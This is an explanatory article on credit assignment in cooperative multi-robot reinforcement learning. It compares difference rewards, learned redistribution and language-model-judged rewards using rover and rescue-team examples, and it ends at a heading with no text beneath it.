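All three methods work poorly when the reward is almost always zero. If every run so far has ended with a score of zero, the best prediction of every action's return is zero. VDN and QMIX have nothing to divide, and COMA subtracts zero from zero. A rare success helps, but the program must still identify which of perhaps hundreds of earlier steps led to it. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) note in *TAR²* that VDN and QMIX often do not handle this timing problem explicitly, and that counterfactual methods such as COMA typically assume more frequent feedback.

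### The difference reward

Wolpert, Tumer and their collaborators worked on a more direct calculation. If G(z) is the team's score for everything that happened, z, and $G(z_{-i})$ is the score without robot i's contribution, the robot's *difference reward* is

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

To see why this reward is aligned, suppose robot i changes its behaviour and the outcome changes from z to z′ while the other robots act as before. The score without robot i is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

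$$D_i(z') - D_i(z) = G(z') - G(z).$$

Any change of its own that raises the robot's reward therefore raises the team's score by exactly the same amount.

The reward is sensitive because the subtraction removes whatever the robot did not affect. In the team of 100, the score is a sum of separate contributions, so $D_i$ is robot i's own contribution. Chance variation in the other 99 robots' results no longer affects the reward, so one try of each action is enough to tell the actions apart. When robots affect one another's results, the reward still depends partly on teammates.

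For example, two rovers on another planet might both photograph a rock worth 10 points, which counts only once toward the team's score, while a rock worth 3 goes unseen. A local reward gives each rover the value of what it photographed. The table compares this case with one in which rover B moves to the other rock.

| | Both at the 10-point rock | B moves to the 3-point rock |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 10 | 13 |
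| Local reward, A and B | 10 and 10 | 10 and 3 |
| Difference reward, A and B | 0 and 0 | 10 and 3 |

At first, each rover has a difference reward of 0, because the team would still score 10 if one of them were removed. When B moves, its difference reward and the team's score both rise by 3. But B's local reward falls from 10 to 3, so a rover that learns from the local reward will stay where it is.

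In the table, A's difference reward rises from 0 to 10 even though A did nothing new, because its photograph is no longer a duplicate. The difference rewards also don't have to add up to the team's score. At the start they total 0, although the team has earned 10. Each one measures how the team's score would change if that robot's contribution were missing, which is useful for learning but is not a fair division of the points.

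In the rescue task, this calculation would credit the rubble robot for a treated victim if the medical robot could not have reached the victim without its help. The rubble robot would earn nothing for moving rubble that blocked nobody.

### Tests with simulated rovers

Yliniemi and colleagues tested these rewards with simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest. One layout had several low-value points on the left and a single high-value point on the right, so the best plan was to send one rover right and spread the others out on the left. A small neural network steered each rover using eight sensor readings, which summarised how many rovers and points lay in each direction and how near they were.

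The researchers first measured how aligned and sensitive each reward was in different situations. The local reward was sensitive everywhere but poorly aligned when a moderate number of rovers and points were nearby, the situation the rovers met most often. The team reward was well aligned but had very low sensitivity almost everywhere. The difference reward did well on both measures.

A map of the terrain showed the effect of poor alignment. To reach the valuable point, a rover had to cross a stretch in the middle. The local reward penalised rovers for entering part of that stretch, although crossing it helped the team. With the difference reward, rovers could cross by two routes without penalty, even when they could sense only nearby rovers and points.

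After training, all the teams scored between 0.65 and 0.90. When the rovers could observe almost everything, the difference reward did best, followed by the team reward and then the local reward. Yliniemi and colleagues then reduced the communication radius from 100 units to 1. Teams with the difference reward kept performing well, while those with the team reward lost a significant part of their score. Results for the local reward did not change, because that reward does not depend on other rovers. At the smallest radii, teams with the team reward recovered slightly. The researchers attribute this to rovers behaving more selfishly when they could no longer sense one another.

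### Estimating what would have happened

The obvious objection is that this method requires knowing what the team would have scored without the robot. In a simulator, a program can often remove the robot and calculate the score again. Outside a simulator, the calculation requires a formula for the score and information about what every robot did, and the robots rarely have either.

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, answer that each robot can estimate the missing number for itself. After every step, the system broadcasts the team's score. Each robot trains a small model, $\hat{G}_i$, to predict that score from its own state and action. It then asks the model for the score it would expect if the robot had been in a fixed default state $c_s$ and taken a default action $c_a$, and subtracts the answer:

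$$\hat{D}_i = G(s, a) - \hat{G}_i(c_s, c_a).$$

They tested the estimate with rovers and with a crowding problem, in which 1,000 agents each chose one of ten nights to visit a bar, and each night was best with about ten visitors.

| Task | Estimate compared with the team reward | Estimate compared with the exact difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rovers | 23 percent better | 88 percent of its performance |
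| 100 rovers | 49 percent better | 79 percent of its performance |
| Bar problem, 1,000 agents | Almost 10 times better | Nearly the same, but slower to learn |

The estimate is not guaranteed to align with the team's score. In a million random rover situations, the robot's model matched the team's score on whether a move was good 94 percent of the time with 10 rovers, but only 78 percent with 100. The model also reflects what teammates usually do, not what they did on this step, so subtracting its prediction leaves some of the noise that the exact calculation removes. Even so, the estimate's advantage over the team reward grew with team size, as expected from the argument about noise.

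Colby and colleagues also tested the learned policies on five wheeled robots, with ten people serving as the points to observe. The robots fully observed nine of the ten within 58 seconds. When the people regrouped into clusters of eight and two, the robots found all ten, although one robot failed to find a safe path. The test shows that the policies work outside the simulator, but it does not compare the rewards, because the researchers ran no robots trained with the team reward.

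### When one robot is not enough

Credit is harder to assign when several robots must act at once. Suppose a point worth 10 counts only if two rovers observe it together. If one rover reaches it alone, the team scores 0, just as it would without that rover. The rover's difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as if it had stayed away. When a second rover arrives, each gets a difference reward of 10, but until that happens by chance, neither is rewarded for going there. Researchers call such tasks *tightly coupled* and call the number of robots required the *coupling factor*.

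D++, which Aida Rahmattalabi and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with this by asking what would happen if the robot had company. The program adds n imaginary copies of the robot and divides the gain by n:

$$D_i^{++}(n) = \frac{G(z \text{ with } n \text{ copies of } i \text{ added}) - G(z)}{n}.$$

The lone rover would complete the observation with one copy beside it, so it receives (10 − 0) / 1 = 10 for being in the right place. If the point needed three rovers, two copies would be necessary and the reward would be 5. The program must be able to calculate scores for teams that include robots that do not exist. Copies are also less useful when the robots have different jobs. A second medical robot outside a blocked doorway cannot clear it, so the program would need a way to select a rubble robot instead of a copy.

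A more recent proposal rewards exploration that helps the team as a whole. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, compare what robot i observes now, $x_i$, with what it observed one step earlier, $y_i$, given the other robots' current observations, $x_{-i}$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{-i})}{p(y_i \mid x_{-i})}.$$

The program estimates these probabilities by searching its memory for similar team observations. It then reverses the sign of the result, makes it positive and caps it at 5. In effect, a robot gets a larger reward for moving into a situation with few close matches in memory than for staying where it was.

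In the hardest rover tests, all the rovers in a team of three to six had to observe one distant point together. The team scored 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. Rovers given a bonus for exploring individually never succeeded, while rovers given the new reward learned to score highly. In tests with two points to observe and teams of six to ten, the individual bonus achieved moderate results and the new reward again did better.

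These results only partly support deriving each robot's credit from the team's score, because the added reward comes from what the robots observe. In the rover tests, the researchers also multiplied this reward by a point's value whenever a rover came within observing range, which gives a lone rover some credit for arriving. This resembles the progress rewards that designers write by hand. Aydeniz and colleagues did not compare their reward with D++, and they expect their reward's probability estimates to become less accurate in larger teams.

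### Robots that act in turn

Some teams work in a fixed order, like robot arms along an assembly line. An early placement can help or hurt the team both directly and by changing what the later arms do. Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC to credit both effects without training a critic or running the task again.

COSAC first collects a batch of runs and fits the team reward as a sum of one term for each robot's action, $\varphi_1(a_1) + \dots + \varphi_K(a_K)$. Robot k's credit is then

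$$A_k = \underbrace{\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_k \mid a_{<k}]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi_j \mid a_{\le k}] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_j \mid a_{<k}]\big)}_{\text{effect on later robots}}.$$

Here $a_{<k}$ means the actions of the earlier robots, and $a_{\le k}$ also includes robot k's own. To estimate the effect on later robots, the program resamples their actions several times from their current policies and scores them with the fitted terms. Suppose an arm's placement is worth 4 points when its usual choices average 3, but it leads the next arm to make choices worth 3 points instead of 5. The direct effect is +1 and the later effect is −2, so the arm's credit is −1.

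In an abstract test with a known reward, Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same credit. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. With two agents, MA-GRPO did slightly better, with a regret of 0.116 against COSAC's 0.125. With ten agents, MA-GRPO's regret rose to 0.125 and COSAC's fell to 0.102.

They also simulated five robots that each chose one of four positions for an object. On a peg board, the reward was a weighted share of correctly placed pegs, so it was the sum of the robots' contributions. In balanced loading, the robots placed weights on a beam and the reward depended on how level the beam was, so the value of each placement depended on the others. Half the tests included random placement errors. The table gives the average reward over 60 rounds of training.

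| Task | Shared credit (MA-GRPO) | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Peg board, exact placement | 0.892 | 0.944 |
| Peg board, random errors | 0.879 | 0.909 |
| Balanced loading, exact placement | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Balanced loading, random errors | 0.927 | 0.950 |

COSAC learned faster in all four tests but did not always produce a better team. On the peg board, the methods ended with similar rewards. In balanced loading with random errors, COSAC finished at 0.977, below MA-GRPO (0.980) and a third method, HA-GRPO (0.989). The comparison also somewhat favours COSAC, because the researchers tuned the learning rate and sampling settings for COSAC and then used them for every method.

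A sum of separate terms for each agent can fail badly when the reward depends on a combination of actions. In one game, two agents each picked one of four actions and scored only if their choices were both odd or both even. With separate terms for each agent, COSAC had a regret of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for shared credit. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084. The number of such terms grows quickly with team size, and someone has to decide which to include, so the method again relies partly on the designer's judgement.

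### Splitting the score over time

COSAC's robots each act once, but a rescue robot acts hundreds of times, so a program also has to decide which of its actions deserve credit. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) uses a simple rule that spreads an episode's total reward evenly over all its steps. The reward for an action in a given state is the average total of past episodes in which the robot took that action in that state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the action appeared in four episodes with scaled totals of 0, 0, 1 and 1, its reward is 0.5. Actions that often lead to success gradually get higher rewards than others, and the robot gets feedback at every step.

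In tests with coupling factors from 1 to 4, rover teams trained with this method learned faster and observed more points than teams trained on the original sparse reward. The method still does not distinguish a useful robot from an idle one in the same episode.

TAR², from Kapoor and colleagues, learns to split the total over both time and robots. If R is the team's reward for the whole episode, robot i receives

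$$r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}^{\text{agent}} \; w_t^{\text{time}} \; R$$

at step t. The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the robot weights add up to 1 at each step, so the pieces always total R. Suppose a rescue earns 10 points. If the program gives 30 percent of the credit to the step on which the doorway opened, and 90 percent of that to the rubble robot, the robot receives 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 for that step.

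A neural network learns the weights by predicting the episode's total from the robots' observations and actions. It also uses the final outcome, so the same early action can earn different credit in a success and a failure. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the resulting rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and therefore preserve the best policies. In practice, errors in the learned weights can give one robot credit at a teammate's expense, because the shares at each step add up to 1.

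In three simulated football tasks and three StarCraft-style combat scenarios, TAR² learned faster and reached higher rewards than four other ways of redistributing the score. The even split of Gangwani and colleagues stopped improving early. In the football tasks, TAR² also matched or outperformed dense rewards based on the game's own step-by-step scoring, including one that rewarded each player for its individual contributions. This is direct evidence that credit learned from the team's result can compete with hand-written rewards.

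However, the tests delayed rewards more than they made them rare. The researchers added up the games' frequent rewards and withheld the total until the end of each episode, so a team that had made only partial progress could still have a reward to divide. A rescue team that scores only for treated victims has no reward to learn from until it treats the first one.

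## The case for letting a language model judge each robot

A person watching the rescue robots could tell which of them was helping before the first victim was treated. Anyone who knows the goal can see that the rubble robot is heading for the wrong doorway, but few people could say whether the penalty should be 0.2 points or 2. Because people find it easier to describe a task than to assign a number to each part of it, a third group of researchers has the designer write a description, which a large language model uses to judge each robot's moves.

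The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a program fits a reward to their choices. Collecting enough comparisons takes a lot of human work, so later researchers had language models make them instead, though the models sometimes choose wrongly. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for a reward that tolerates such errors and tested it on single agents. Four months later, Lin and colleagues extended the approach to teams and called it LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment).

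### From a description to a reward

LCA starts with a description of the team's goal, the main steps and the surroundings. If nobody has written one, the designer can derive it from the team reward by letting a team run until it happens to finish the task. The few states with a positive reward are landmarks on the way to the goal, and the team should avoid those with a negative reward. This works only if the team reward is simple and has no penalty for each time step.

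The program then collects pairs of states from before and after a single step. It describes each pair from one robot's point of view, labelling that robot "ego" and the others "teammate", and asks the language model which state is better, considering whether the ego robot's action helped the team. Then it does the same for the next robot. If one robot moves towards a switch while the other moves away from one, a single ranking for the whole team is ambiguous because the two moves cancel out. Asking about each robot separately allows the model to rank the second state as better for one robot and worse for the other.

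To turn these answers into numbers, LCA trains a neural network $\sigma_i$ that gives a score to each of robot i's observations. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to infer scores from paired comparisons. The probability that state b ranks above state a is

$$P(b \succ a) = \frac{e^{\sigma_i(b)}}{e^{\sigma_i(a)} + e^{\sigma_i(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma_i(b) - \sigma_i(a))}}.$$

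Two states with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of ranking first. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the language model's actual answers are as likely as possible. The robot's reward for a step is then the change in its score:

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o_i') - \sigma_i(o_i),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are its observations before and after the step. There is one exception. A robot that stays still gets a reward of 0, whatever happens to its score.

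The language model is used only before the robots start to practise. The trained network can score states that the language model was never given, so a few thousand answers from the language model can supply rewards for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### When the answers contradict each other

A language model may rank the same two states differently when it gets the same question twice. Suppose it ranks b above a in a fraction c of its answers. For that pair alone, the scores that fit best satisfy

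$$\sigma_i(b) - \sigma_i(a) = \ln\frac{c}{1 - c}.$$

If three out of four answers favour b, the difference between the two scores is about 1.1. If the answers split evenly, the difference is 0, and so is the reward for moving from a to b. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a master's thesis that presents both the single-agent method and LCA, proves that the two scores converge as the answers become less consistent. When the model's answers are inconsistent, the robot therefore gets no guidance instead of bad guidance, but the reward becomes sparse again in those cases.

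Asking the model to rank the same pair several times helps most when its errors are independent. If each answer is right 70 percent of the time, a single answer gives the wrong ranking 30 percent of the time. With four independent answers, the majority is wrong in only 8 percent of cases, and the vote is tied in another 26 percent. Lin and colleagues simulated rankings that were right only 60 percent of the time in the hardest of the 2024 paper's three grid worlds, where an agent had to unlock two doors. The agent's average return was about 0 with one answer per pair, but almost optimal with ten.

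Fitting the scores also removes some errors without any repetition, because the network must fit many similar pairs at once. In the simplest grid world, the language model Mixtral ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly, and the network trained on its answers ranked 89 percent correctly. The benefit was smaller when the answers were close to guesses. In a world with one locked door, Llama-3 8B, a small model, was right on 54 percent of pairs, and the network trained on its answers was right on 55 percent. GPT-4 was right on at least 98 percent in all three worlds.

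Neither remedy corrects an error that the language model makes every time. One of the 2024 tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must move forward without falling. The prompt asked the language models to compare the robot's speed in two states, and the weaker models then encouraged it to go faster, a slightly different goal. Lin and colleagues suspect this is why their reward did worse than the raw scores on Hopper when Mixtral or Llama-3 8B supplied the rankings.

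### The Two-Switch task

In Two-Switch, two identical agents start at random positions in the upper room of a grid world, and at least one of them must reach a target in the lower room. The door between the rooms opens only after the agents have triggered two switches. The agents can see each other but cannot communicate, and the fastest plan is for each to trigger one switch.

Under the task's ordinary team reward, both agents get 1 point whenever either of them triggers a switch or reaches the target. They also get 1 point for finishing, minus a penalty that grows with time. If one agent learns about the switches first, it may trigger both, and its partner gets 2 points for standing still. Sharing the work would reduce the time penalty, but the reward gives the idle agent no signal that it should have gone to the other switch.

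The agents can also get stuck if each tries to guess the other's plan from its last move. An agent that sees its partner turn towards the left switch heads for the right one, then turns back when the partner hesitates, and neither reaches a switch. LCA's prompt therefore tells the language model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. The ego agent then earns rewards for doing its own share and has no reason to compensate for a lazy partner. The assumption about the teammate is often false early in training, when both agents act roughly at random. It would also be wrong for a robot whose teammate had broken down.

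Lin and colleagues trained one scoring network for both agents on 4,400 state pairs, then trained the agents for about 250,000 steps with each of three random seeds. For comparison, they trained teams with QMIX, with VDN, with MAPPO and the team reward, and with MAPPO and an extra hand-written point for the agent that triggered a switch or reached the target. The rankings for LCA came from three language models and from a hand-written rule for the task. In a separate test, they flipped a random share of the rule's rankings.

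| Source of the rankings | Rankings per pair | Result in Two-Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 1 | Optimal return |
| GPT-4o | 1 | Optimal return |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 1 | Slower learning |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 2 | Optimal return |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | No useful policy |
| Rule with 30 percent flipped | 1 | Failure |
| Rule with 30 percent flipped | 4 | Some useful policies |
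| Rule with 20 percent flipped | 4 | Optimal return |

With GPT-4o's rankings, the agents learned faster than all the comparison teams, and their results varied less between seeds. The hand-written individual reward also credits each agent separately, but only when the agent triggers a switch or reaches the target. LCA rewards an agent for each useful step toward those goals.

The rule's success complicates the argument for language models, because a designer who could say which of two states was better did not need GPT-4o for this task. The result supports rewards based on comparisons, whether a rule or a language model makes them. The language model's advantage is that nobody has to write a new rule for each task.

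The flipped rankings are an easier test than a real language model's errors, because random errors are independent and average out over repeated answers. The results for the compressed Llama model are better evidence, because the model made the errors itself and a second answer still helped.

### What the comparisons leave open

QMIX and VDN did badly within LCA's training budget, but Lin and colleagues note that both learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, when LCA's training has already ended. The experiment therefore shows that LCA needs fewer steps, but not that its final policies would be better if every method could train for as long as it needed. Extra steps take little time in a small grid world, but on physical robots or in a slow simulator they could determine which method is practical.

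The teams also differed in both their rewards and their learning algorithms. LCA's agents learned with IPPO, in which each agent trains on its own, while the teams with hand-written rewards used MAPPO, which has a central critic. None of the comparison teams used a difference reward, which a program could calculate in a simulator this simple.

Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but it lacks the discount factor of the exact form. The difference is easy to isolate:

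$$\sigma(s') - \sigma(s) = \underbrace{\gamma\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)}_{\text{exact shaping}} + (1 - \gamma)\,\sigma(s').$$

In effect, LCA adds a small reward at each step for being in a high-scoring state. In the earlier example, a rubble robot can be away from a doorway (score 0) or at it (score 5), and the discount factor is 0.9. Under exact shaping, a trip to the doorway and back earns nothing. Under LCA's formula it earns 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and a robot that shuttles back and forth forever earns about 2.6. If the cleared doorway has a score of 10, going there and clearing it earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, so the robot still does better by finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a round trip earns only 0.05.

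This fits the single-agent tests, where Lin found that some penalty for time was needed to prevent reward hacking. The designer could subtract a constant at each step or shrink later rewards by a fixed factor. The agent learned well with a wide range of penalties and with a commonly used discount factor of 0.99. When the raw scores served as the reward, many of the same penalties prevented it from learning.

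LCA's formula has no term for the team reward, which is a larger departure from potential-based shaping. The guarantee described earlier applies to shaping added to an existing reward, whose equilibria then stay the same, but LCA's scores have to define the whole task. Putting the discount back would not restore the guarantee and could make matters worse, because if final states score zero, exact shaping gives every policy the same total. A robot with no other reward would then earn no more by finishing the task than by failing.

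The rule for standing still also breaks the cancellation. Suppose one agent is waiting when its partner triggers a switch, and the waiting agent's score rises by 3. Exact shaping would reward it for its partner's work, while LCA gives it nothing, which discourages laziness and makes the reward more sensitive to the agent's own actions. But the rule also creates another opportunity for reward hacking, because an agent could avoid losses by standing still whenever its score was about to fall, then collect rewards again when it rose.

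Finding state pairs to rank is also a problem outside a simulator. LCA assumes that a program can sample them at random from anywhere in the task, which Lin acknowledges is not true of the real world. Lin proposes alternating between training the robots and ranking the states they reach.

### Comparing robots instead of states

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, 2025), a language model acts as the critic and gives each agent a reward at every time step. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another method, QLLM, in which a language model writes a program that calculates each agent's credit.

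*MARS-RA* asks a model that can read images which of two robots is contributing more to the team. At each decision, the program shows the model what the two robots' cameras see. It asks about every pair twice, in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first. A win counts as 1 and a tie gives each robot 0.5. The program fits the Bradley–Terry model to these results, this time with a score for each robot instead of each state, and converts the scores into shares $\psi_i$ that add up to 1. Each robot then learns from

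$$\tilde{r}_i = R + \rho\,[\gamma\psi_i' - \psi_i],$$

where R is the team reward, ρ is a weight chosen by the designer, and $\psi_i'$ is the robot's share at the next decision. This is the exact potential-based form, and the program sets the share to 0 at the end of an episode.

Because the shares add up to 1, one robot's share can rise only if another's falls. Suppose robot A wins one comparison with robot B and ties the other, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. At the next decision they tie both comparisons, so each has a share of 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, B receives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.245 and A receives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.255, even if A is working as well as before. If both robots improve equally, their shares stay the same and the comparisons add no reward for the improvement.

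The researchers tested the method on MARS-Bench, a set of three simulated tasks they built. In one, two robots have to pass through a doorway without colliding. In another, three have to herd sheep into another room, and in the third, four have to collect all the balls in a room. The team gets 1 point for success and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. Robots drop out when their batteries run down and return later, so the size of the team changes during an episode. The researchers trained each method for 50 million steps with five random seeds and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the comparisons.

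| Task | Robots | Success with the team reward alone | Success with *MARS-RA* | Accuracy of Gemini's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Gate | 2 | 2 percent | 52 percent | 63 percent |
| Herd Sheep | 3 | 6 percent | 68 percent | 77 percent |
| Collect Ball | 4 | 3 percent | 46 percent | 70 percent |

QMIX and COMA learned no meaningful cooperation, and none of the other methods reached 50 percent on any task. One of these methods used the same model and shaping but asked the model to score each robot's contribution from 0 to 1. Its results fluctuated during training and ended lower, although it came fairly close in the ball task, where progress is easy to see. This supports the idea that language models, like people, are better at comparing contributions than at scoring them. The advantage depends on the task, though, since direct scores worked about as well as comparisons in Overcooked,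 a kitchen game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup.

Gemini's judgements were far from perfect but fairly consistent. It produced a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 9 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random answers. Most mistakes happened when all the robots were facing a wall and their cameras showed nothing useful. GPT-5.1 was about as accurate as Gemini, averaging 72 percent over the three tasks, while three small open models averaged between 43 and 52 percent. Teams did better with more accurate models and with more comparisons per decision, and the extra comparisons helped the weaker models most.

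The researchers measured accuracy against a dense reward that they had written using the simulator's internal data, which gave them a correct answer for every comparison. They used this reward only for analysis, so the experiment shows that comparisons are much better than a sparse team reward, but not whether they are better than a dense reward that a designer has already written.

The method also worked to some extent on physical robots. The researchers scanned a real room, trained two robots in a simulated copy of it with a small open model as the judge, and then ran the doorway task in the real room. The robots succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts (64 percent), close to their 67 percent in simulation. They did not need the language model after training.

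### Searching for a reward program

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) use a language model to write a short program that calculates an extra reward for each agent. The model is given a description of the task and a list of the data the simulator provides. The agents train on the team reward plus a fixed multiple of this extra reward. If a program crashes or breaks the rules on inputs and outputs, the model can try to repair it.

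The search runs for two generations of four programs each. A new team trains from scratch on each program, and the researchers rank the programs by the sparse team reward alone. A program therefore can't rank higher by giving agents large rewards for useless work. This guards against the problem in Alqithami's tests, where teams with higher average rewards completed fewer tasks. Before the second generation, the language model also receives measurements of how the agents behaved, such as how unevenly the extra rewards were shared and how strongly each agent's actions depended on its partner's.

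The tests used four Overcooked kitchens, in which a team earns 20 points for each soup. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode.

| Kitchen | Sparse reward only | Best program, first generation | Best program, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
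| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where agents block each other in a circular corridor, and in Forced Coordination, where one agent can reach the ingredients and only the other can cook them. In Forced Coordination, the second generation also divided the extra rewards more evenly, which makes sense because each agent depends on the other and both need guidance.

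These gains are relative to a sparse reward, so they do not show whether the programs are better than rewards shaped by a competent designer. The search also had up to eight attempts per kitchen, so luck plays a larger role than it would in a single run. The spread that Urgun and Gungor report comes from different test episodes and does not show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

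Selecting programs by the sparse reward works only if at least one leads to some success. In a harder rescue task, all eight teams might finish without treating a victim, and the program that came closest would look no better than the rest. LCA's rankings avoid this limitation because the language model can rank one state above another even if the team has never scored.

### What the designer still decides

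All three methods reduce the number of amounts that a designer has to set, but they leave other choices open.

| | LCA | *MARS-RA* | Urgun and Gungor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the language model supplies | Which of two states is better for one robot | Which of two robots contributes more | Programs that calculate extra rewards |
| What the designer writes | Task description, main steps, prompt | Task rules, prompt, team reward | Task description, list of available data, team reward |
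| What the designer sets | Number of state pairs and of rankings per pair | Shaping weight, number of comparisons | Shaping weight, number of programs, selection rule |

The prompt can contain much of the solution. For the rescue task, LCA's prompt states that the medical robot should first treat the victims it can reach, and it marks the rubble that blocks the only way to a victim. A designer who can write this already knows much of what a good team would do. Describing it in words is still easier than turning it into a reward for every situation, but a mistake in the description would affect thousands of rankings, as the speed comparison did for Hopper.

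The shaping weight has to be tuned, but only roughly. On MARS-Bench, success rates hardly changed for weights between 0.1 and 1. In the sheep task they were 66 to 68 percent in that range, but fell to 52 percent at a weight of 0.03 and 51 percent at 5. A designer still has to run a few trials to find a workable value.

Language models could also choose the weights, but there is some evidence that they do it poorly. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write separate parts of a reward for single simulated robots and for pairs of robot hands. The full method combines the model's proposed weights with a measure of how closely each part of the reward followed the robot's performance during training. When the language model set the weights without this measure, performance on three test tasks fell to an average of 64 percent of the full method's. Most of the drop came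 from one task, stacking blocks, where results varied widely even with the full method. The choice of language model had a larger effect, as the average fell to 41 percent with GPT-4o, the older model that had worked well for LCA in Two-Switch.

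## Does the reward reach the robot that caused the failure? A rescue team with two kinds of robot

The rescue example used so far is a version of Victim-Rubble, one of the tasks Lin and colleagues used to test LCA, their method of turning a language model's rankings into rewards. One robot can collect every point available to it and still delay the other. The designer would want the robot that caused the delay to lose reward, but under hand-written individual rewards, the robot that had to wait can lose it instead.

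### The task and its hand-written rewards

The map is a set of rooms with two victims and three pieces of rubble. The medical robot must heal both victims, and the rubble robot must clear all three pieces. One victim is always at the end of a long corridor blocked by two pieces of rubble. The medical robot can reach the other victim from the start, and the third piece of rubble blocks nothing. The robots cannot communicate. It is usually fastest for the rubble robot to clear the blocking pieces first while the medical robot heals the victim it can reach.

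The individual reward gives the rubble robot 1 point for each piece it removes and the medical robot 1 point for each victim it heals. Both rules reward work the task requires, since it ends only when all the rubble is gone and both victims are healed. But the rubble robot gets the same reward for removing the harmless piece as for removing one that blocks the corridor. The medical robot gets nothing while it waits for a path it cannot open, even if it is waiting in the right place.

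Under the team reward, both robots receive 1 point whenever either of them removes rubble or heals a victim, and another point when the team finishes, minus a penalty that grows with time. In their comparison, Lin and colleagues added the individual points to this team reward.

### An invented layout

A small invented layout shows how the individual reward can favour the wrong order. The rubble robot stands on a line, with the harmless piece 3 steps to its left and the blocking pieces to its right, 6 and 7 steps away. Clearing a piece takes no extra time, and the discount factor is 0.95.

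If the robot goes left first, it clears the harmless piece at step 3, walks 9 steps back and clears the blocking pieces at steps 12 and 13. If it goes right first, it clears the blocking pieces at steps 6 and 7 and the harmless one at step 17. Its returns are

$$\text{harmless first: } 0.95^3 + 0.95^{12} + 0.95^{13} = 1.91,$$

$$\text{blocking first: } 0.95^6 + 0.95^7 + 0.95^{17} = 1.85.$$

The robot earns more with the order that opens the path at step 13 than with the one that opens it at step 7. A higher discount factor does not correct this. At 0.99 the returns are 2.73 and 2.72, which still favours the harmless piece. When the discount factor is close to 1, the comparison depends almost entirely on the sum of the three clearing times, which is 28 for the order that opens the path later and 30 for the other.

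Suppose the medical robot has healed the first victim, is waiting at the rubble, and needs 5 steps to reach the far victim once the path is open. It heals that victim at step 18 if the rubble robot goes left first, and at step 12 otherwise. The point is worth 0.40 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. Going left first raises the rubble robot's own return by 0.06 and lowers its partner's by 0.14. The medical robot did not cause this loss and could not have avoided it. It may even wrongly learn that waiting at the corridor is less valuable than it would be with a better partner.

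In this layout, the team reward correctly favors clearing the blocking pieces first. Each robot's return from the three pieces of rubble and the far victim is 2.31 if the harmless piece is cleared first and 2.39 if the blocking pieces are. Adding the individual points to the team reward, as in the comparison, shrinks this advantage from 0.08 to 0.02.

However, the team reward also goes to idle robots. If the medical robot heals the first victim at step 4, a rubble robot that has not moved receives a point worth 0.81. A difference reward based only on healed victims would stop rewarding idleness, but it would give the rubble robot nothing for clearing just one of the two blocking pieces, because the corridor stays shut until both are gone.

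This doesn't mean the rubble robot should always start with the blocking pieces. The next table shows the step at which the whole task ends for different distances to the harmless piece and different corridor lengths.

| Steps to the harmless piece | Order with the higher individual reward | End of task, 5-step corridor | End of task, 10-step corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless first | 14 harmless first, 15 blocking first | 19 harmless first, 17 blocking first |
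| 3 | Harmless first | 18 harmless first, 17 blocking first | 23 harmless first, 17 blocking first |
| 5 | Blocking first | 22 harmless first, 19 blocking first | 27 harmless first, 19 blocking first |

With the short corridor, the individual reward favours the slower order in only one of the three rows, where that order takes one step longer. With the long corridor, it favours the slower order in two rows, where that order takes up to six steps longer. The rubble robot's reward is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how far the medical robot still has to go.

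A larger reward for clearing blocking rubble can make the rubble robot start there, but to be right in all these cases, the reward would have to depend on the map and on the medical robot's position. In the middle row, anything above about 1.16 points per blocking piece is enough. The top row takes about 3.5 points, which would be right for the long corridor and wrong for the short one. If the medical robot is busy with the first victim until step 13, both orders in the middle row end at step 18 with the short corridor, so clearing the blocking rubble first saves no time.

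### LCA's results

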